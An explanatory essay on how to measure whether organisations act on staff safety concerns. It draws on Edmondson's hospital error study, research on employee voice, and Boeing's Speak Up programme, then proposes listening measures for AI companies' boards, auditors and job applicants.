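In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found more detected drug errors in hospital units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching (a correlation of 0.74). She had expected better-led units to have fewer errors. The study compared eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by checking patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days.

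Edmondson's explanation is that people in the better-led units were more willing to report errors, and two of her checks support it. A second researcher, who had not seen the error rates or survey answers, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates for all but one unit. Edmondson also separated the errors by how they were discovered. Errors known only from voluntary reports had a correlation of 0.79 with coaching, but the correlation was 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, too weak to distinguish from zero with eight units. If well-coached nurses had made more mistakes, the second correlation would probably have been stronger.

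In Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, a nurse from one of the less open units recalls being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the more open units often wore scrubs instead of business suits and talked about their own mistakes.

Edmondson could not separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected, so her results don't show that open units are safer. They do show why a count is ambiguous:

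Reports received = problems people notice × share of those problems they report

Suppose employees at one company notice 20 problems and report 75 percent of them, while employees at another notice 60 and report 20 percent. The first company gets 15 reports and the second gets 12, although its employees noticed three times as many problems.

An auditor therefore needs a source that doesn't depend on people's willingness to speak, like the hospital charts. At an AI company, the auditor could search for past launches with both of the conditions that worried the evaluation lead, a test score above the threshold and an unfinished safeguard, and check whether anyone raised a concern. If there were five such launches and only one person spoke up, the company has a problem with people staying silent, even if its reporting line receives many reports.

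### What leaders' behaviour changes

How managers behave seems to affect how much their staff tell them. In *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice* (2007), James Detert and Ethan Burris surveyed 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain. They measured managers' openness, meaning whether staff thought the boss listened, considered ideas fairly and at least sometimes acted on them. Staff who saw their managers as more open spoke up more, apparently because they felt safer doing so. Openness was more consistently linked to speaking up than an inspiring leadership style was. The link was strongest among the best performers, so a dismissive manager may miss the most valuable warnings.

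*Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Amy Edmondson's study of 23 neonatal intensive care units, found that people in higher-status professions generally felt safer speaking up. The gap was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated contributions from everyone. Senior researchers at an AI company may sincerely report that anyone can say anything, so someone judging the company has reason to interview contractors and junior evaluators too.

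Neither pair of researchers randomly assigned managers to behave openly, so some managers may have seemed open because their staff were already outspoken. *Employee Voice and Silence*, Morrison's 2023 review, found the results of the wider research on leadership and voice so inconsistent that it was "unclear how to best advise organizational leaders". For example, a closer relationship with the boss encourages people to speak up only to a point, after which it can discourage them. Supervisors also give higher-status employees more credit for speaking up, even when lower-status employees do it more often.

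The same review reports that employees with more access to formal channels, such as suggestion boxes, used them for helpful ideas but became more selective about raising anything that might disturb group harmony. A new channel could therefore increase the number of reports without bringing in the unwelcome ones.

Both of the 2000s studies measured what employees do. In *Safety listening in organizations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) looked at how listeners respond, defining safety listening as the response to any voice that calls for action to prevent harm. They found 36 existing terms and definitions, most of which, like "deaf ear syndrome", explain a poor response by the listener's motives. But motives are hard to audit, and a well-meaning executive can still fail to act on a concern.

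Responses are easier to observe. The same researchers built a tool called EARS to study how people respond to safety concerns in real conversations, which LSE's *Listening that saves lives* (2025) describes as rarely measured. An auditor could borrow the approach by taking 30 concerns from meeting minutes and message threads and noting what the next person did about each. This takes longer than asking executives whether they listen, but it is more informative because nearly all executives will say they do.

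### Boeing's programme on paper

Boeing introduced a reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019, the year of the second fatal crash of its 737 MAX. It also asked staff to follow a set of behaviours called "Seek, Speak & Listen". Congress later ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, convened a panel of experts. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, considered seven surveys and held over 250 interviews.

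The panel's February 2024 report, published as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that Boeing paid attention to "Speak" but little or none to "Seek" or "Listen". Employees were unsure which reporting system to use, doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to take concerns to their managers. The panel couldn't verify that managers systematically recorded and resolved those concerns. A count of Speak Up reports would therefore have missed most of the concerns employees were raising.

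The panel also found that Boeing did not consistently tell employees the outcome of their reports. A manager who decided on pay and promotions could end up investigating a report from within their own reporting chain. Boeing had taken many steps to protect the independence of employees who approve aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but when the panel asked for data on whether those steps worked, Boeing supplied none. Its safety training figures showed who had completed the course but did not measure whether they had learned anything.

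In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations. By the time of Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), the company had stopped assigning reports to the reporter's direct manager and given reporters a private dashboard to follow their cases. These changes directly address two of the panel's criticisms.

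Boeing also reported that Speak Up submissions rose by 220 percent from 2023 to 2024 and nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, which it attributes to growing trust. A rise of 220 percent means 3.2 times as many submissions, so most of the growth came in 2024, and submissions grew by at most a quarter in 2025. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit, known as a door plug, came off a 737 MAX in flight, slightly injuring eight people. According to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024), submissions in the first two months of that year were more than 500 percent higher than a year earlier, which the company credited to its encouragement of reporting. Alarm about the accident could have caused much of that increase.

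Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports behind the 220 percent increase. Reports could have risen from 100 to 320 or from 5,000 to 16,000, which would mean very different things at a company with well over 150,000 employees.

Survey results are more mixed. In results that Boeing shared with staff in April 2025, just after the year in which reports had tripled, only 42 percent trusted their senior leader to make decisions, explain where the company was heading and deal with employees' concerns. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing trailed other manufacturers on whether leaders responded adequately to concerns and whether employees felt they could raise them without negative consequences. A second survey, in November 2025, found improvement on every repeated question, according to Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds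 with more work to do* (2026), but employees still wanted leaders to listen and take action. Boeing's summary doesn't give a figure for speaking up.

The most useful numbers come from a survey of the employees who approve aircraft for the FAA. The share who felt someone had interfered with their work in the past year fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. An outside firm ran the survey, and the 2024 response rate was good, at 67 percent, but people who fear interference may be less willing to answer. If nonrespondents had experienced interference at twice the rate of respondents, the true 2024 figure would be nearly 12 percent. The decline could still be real, provided the same kinds of people didn't respond each year.

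Findings from outside the company are less encouraging, though some concern older events. Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) reports that an employee pressed a co-worker acting for the FAA to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The co-worker had already found that the plane did not meet the standards. Boeing paid the fine in January 2026, but the FAA's factory findings covered September 2023 to February 2024, so they show little about how Boeing behaves now.

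The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the door plug accident, blamed inadequate training, guidance and oversight at Boeing for the failure to reinstall parts properly. It also found that Boeing had not fully implemented the safety management system it began in 2016, Manufacturing Dive reports. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA convene another independent panel to review the safety culture of Boeing's commercial aircraft division.

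*Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes a more recent, still unproven allegation that Wisk Aero, a Boeing subsidiary, cut required software testing to meet a deadline and then fired the manager who reported it internally.

Fixing a problem with a reporting channel helps only the people who avoid the channel because of that problem. Fortune (2024) reported that two Boeing employees told their union they were afraid to use Boeing's Speak Up channel because the company might ignore them. Boeing called their allegations unsubstantiated. Whether or not the allegations were true, better anonymity would not give someone who expects to be ignored a reason to use the channel.

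Boeing has probably made reporting safer and easier since 2024. But its public figures don't show how many reports led to a change, so outsiders can't tell whether it acts on concerns more often. In November 2026, Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, warned that relying solely on dashboards and reports "is where you might get disconnected" from the factory floor, where difficult information usually surfaces first (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026).

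### Five measures and how they mislead

A board could learn more from five measures of what happens after someone raises a concern. Each can mislead, especially once managers know the board is watching it.

| Measure | How it can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Share of concerns answered | An automatic "thank you" counts as an answer | Count only replies that give a decision and a reason |
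| Time to a reasoned reply | Concerns that never get a reply drop out of the average | List the unanswered ones, and note which replies came too late to matter |
| Share that changed a decision | Leaders can grant easy requests and refuse important ones | Separate serious concerns from minor ones, and read the refusals |
| Recorded framework exceptions | Zero may mean that nobody records them | Compare each launch with its test results and required safeguards |
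| Later careers of people who reported | The numbers are small, and anonymous reporters are missing | Compare them with similar colleagues, and include people who left |

If a company gets ten concerns, answers five of them in three days and never answers the rest, its average reply time is still three days. It could even improve that average by ignoring the hardest concerns. Speed also has to be judged against when the decision will be made. Even a careful reply within 30 days would have reached the evaluation lead after the launch.

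The share of safety concerns that changed a decision has no ideal value. Many concerns are mistaken, so a company that investigates them all and rightly rejects most will have a low share. A share near 100 percent might mean that people raise only the concerns they know leaders will accept. The board can learn more by checking whether the reasons for rejecting a few concerns two years ago still look sound.

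Framework exceptions are the measure most specific to AI companies. If the company in the launch example releases the model on 22 May without the safeguard or a named equivalent, it will have broken section 4.2 without recording an exception. Its log would look better than that of a company whose leaders openly used an escape clause three times and explained why.

People deciding whether to raise a concern care most about how it will affect their careers, but this effect is the hardest to measure. Suppose 12 people raised serious concerns last year and three of them (25 percent) have since left, compared with 15 percent of similar colleagues. At the lower rate, about two of the 12 would have left anyway, so the difference amounts to one person. An auditor should interview all three instead of comparing rates. The company should publish such figures only for several years combined, because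 colleagues could otherwise work out who the 12 were.

All five measures leave out people who said nothing. An outside firm can ask staff, "In the past year, did you hold back a safety concern from someone who could have acted on it?" It should ask separately how often they spoke up, because Sherf and colleagues found that people can speak up often and still hold back often.

### When reports rise and listening gets worse

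The figures below are for an invented AI company that advertised its reporting channel heavily this year.

| | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns reported | 40 | 120 |
| Received any answer | 36 (90%) | 114 (95%) |
| Received a reasoned reply in time to affect the decision | 30 (75%) | 48 (40%) |
| Changed a decision | 10 (25%) | 12 (10%) |
| Concerns about a framework obligation | 10 | 10 |
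| Framework concerns that changed a decision | 6 (60%) | 1 (10%) |
| Recorded framework exceptions | 3 | 0 |
| Staff who held back a safety concern, in an outside survey | 10% | 18% |

The chief executive could truthfully tell the board that reports had tripled, a larger share had received answers, concerns had changed more decisions than last year, and the company had needed no exceptions to its framework. A director who heard only this would probably be pleased.

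The share of concerns that changed a decision fell from 25 to 10 percent. Nearly all the deterioration is in the framework concerns, where the number that changed a decision fell from six to one. Among the other concerns, four of 30 (13 percent) changed a decision last year and 11 of 110 (10 percent) this year. A fall in the overall share might be harmless, because advertising a channel tends to attract minor complaints, so the director can check by looking at the two groups separately.

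Leaders turned down nine framework concerns this year and recorded no exceptions. Either all nine employees were mistaken about what the framework required, or the company departed from it at least once without recording an exception. All nine could have been mistaken, particularly if last year's concerns led the company to fix its worst problems. Ten concerns a year are too few for percentages to show which explanation is right, but a director could read the nine files in an afternoon to check.

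The survey result is another warning sign, because more people are holding something back even though more are speaking up. If staff have noticed what happens to framework concerns, they may be reporting broken test equipment but keeping quiet about launches.

### What AI companies publish

A published whistleblowing policy shows only how a company intends to treat concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative uses the term "Level 2 transparency" for publishing statistics on how often staff use internal channels and how the company resolves their concerns. In late 2025, Transformer reported that OpenAI had not committed to this, and that it was unclear whether Anthropic would commit to it in the policy it was about to publish. Anyone assessing either company now can check whether it has published these statistics and, if not, ask why.

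If companies publish these figures, the number of reports alone would be the least useful, as Boeing's example shows. Companies should give the actual number as well as the percentage change, define what counts as a concern and an answer, and keep the definitions the same from year to year.

Detailed accounts of single cases can partly fill the gap. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach gives dates for several alerts and describes how staff responded to each, so readers can judge the responses. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late. But companies choose which cases to describe, and they cannot easily leave out a breach that is already public.

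Directors of large developers covered by California's SB 53 can more easily judge whether their company listens, because it must show them covered employees' reports and its responses every quarter. They can ask staff to add the date of each reasoned reply and the decision it affected. The state attorney general's annual summaries of reports made to the state may help regulators and the public, but they will not cover concerns that employees raise only inside the company.

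A job applicant has less access but can still ask a manager, "When did a safety concern last change a release, and what is the person who raised it doing now?" The manager may have to leave out confidential details, but someone at a company that listens should be able to outline at least one case. It also helps to ask a junior evaluator the same question separately. If the manager describes a delayed launch but the evaluator has never heard of a concern changing anything, the applicant should ask a former employee too.
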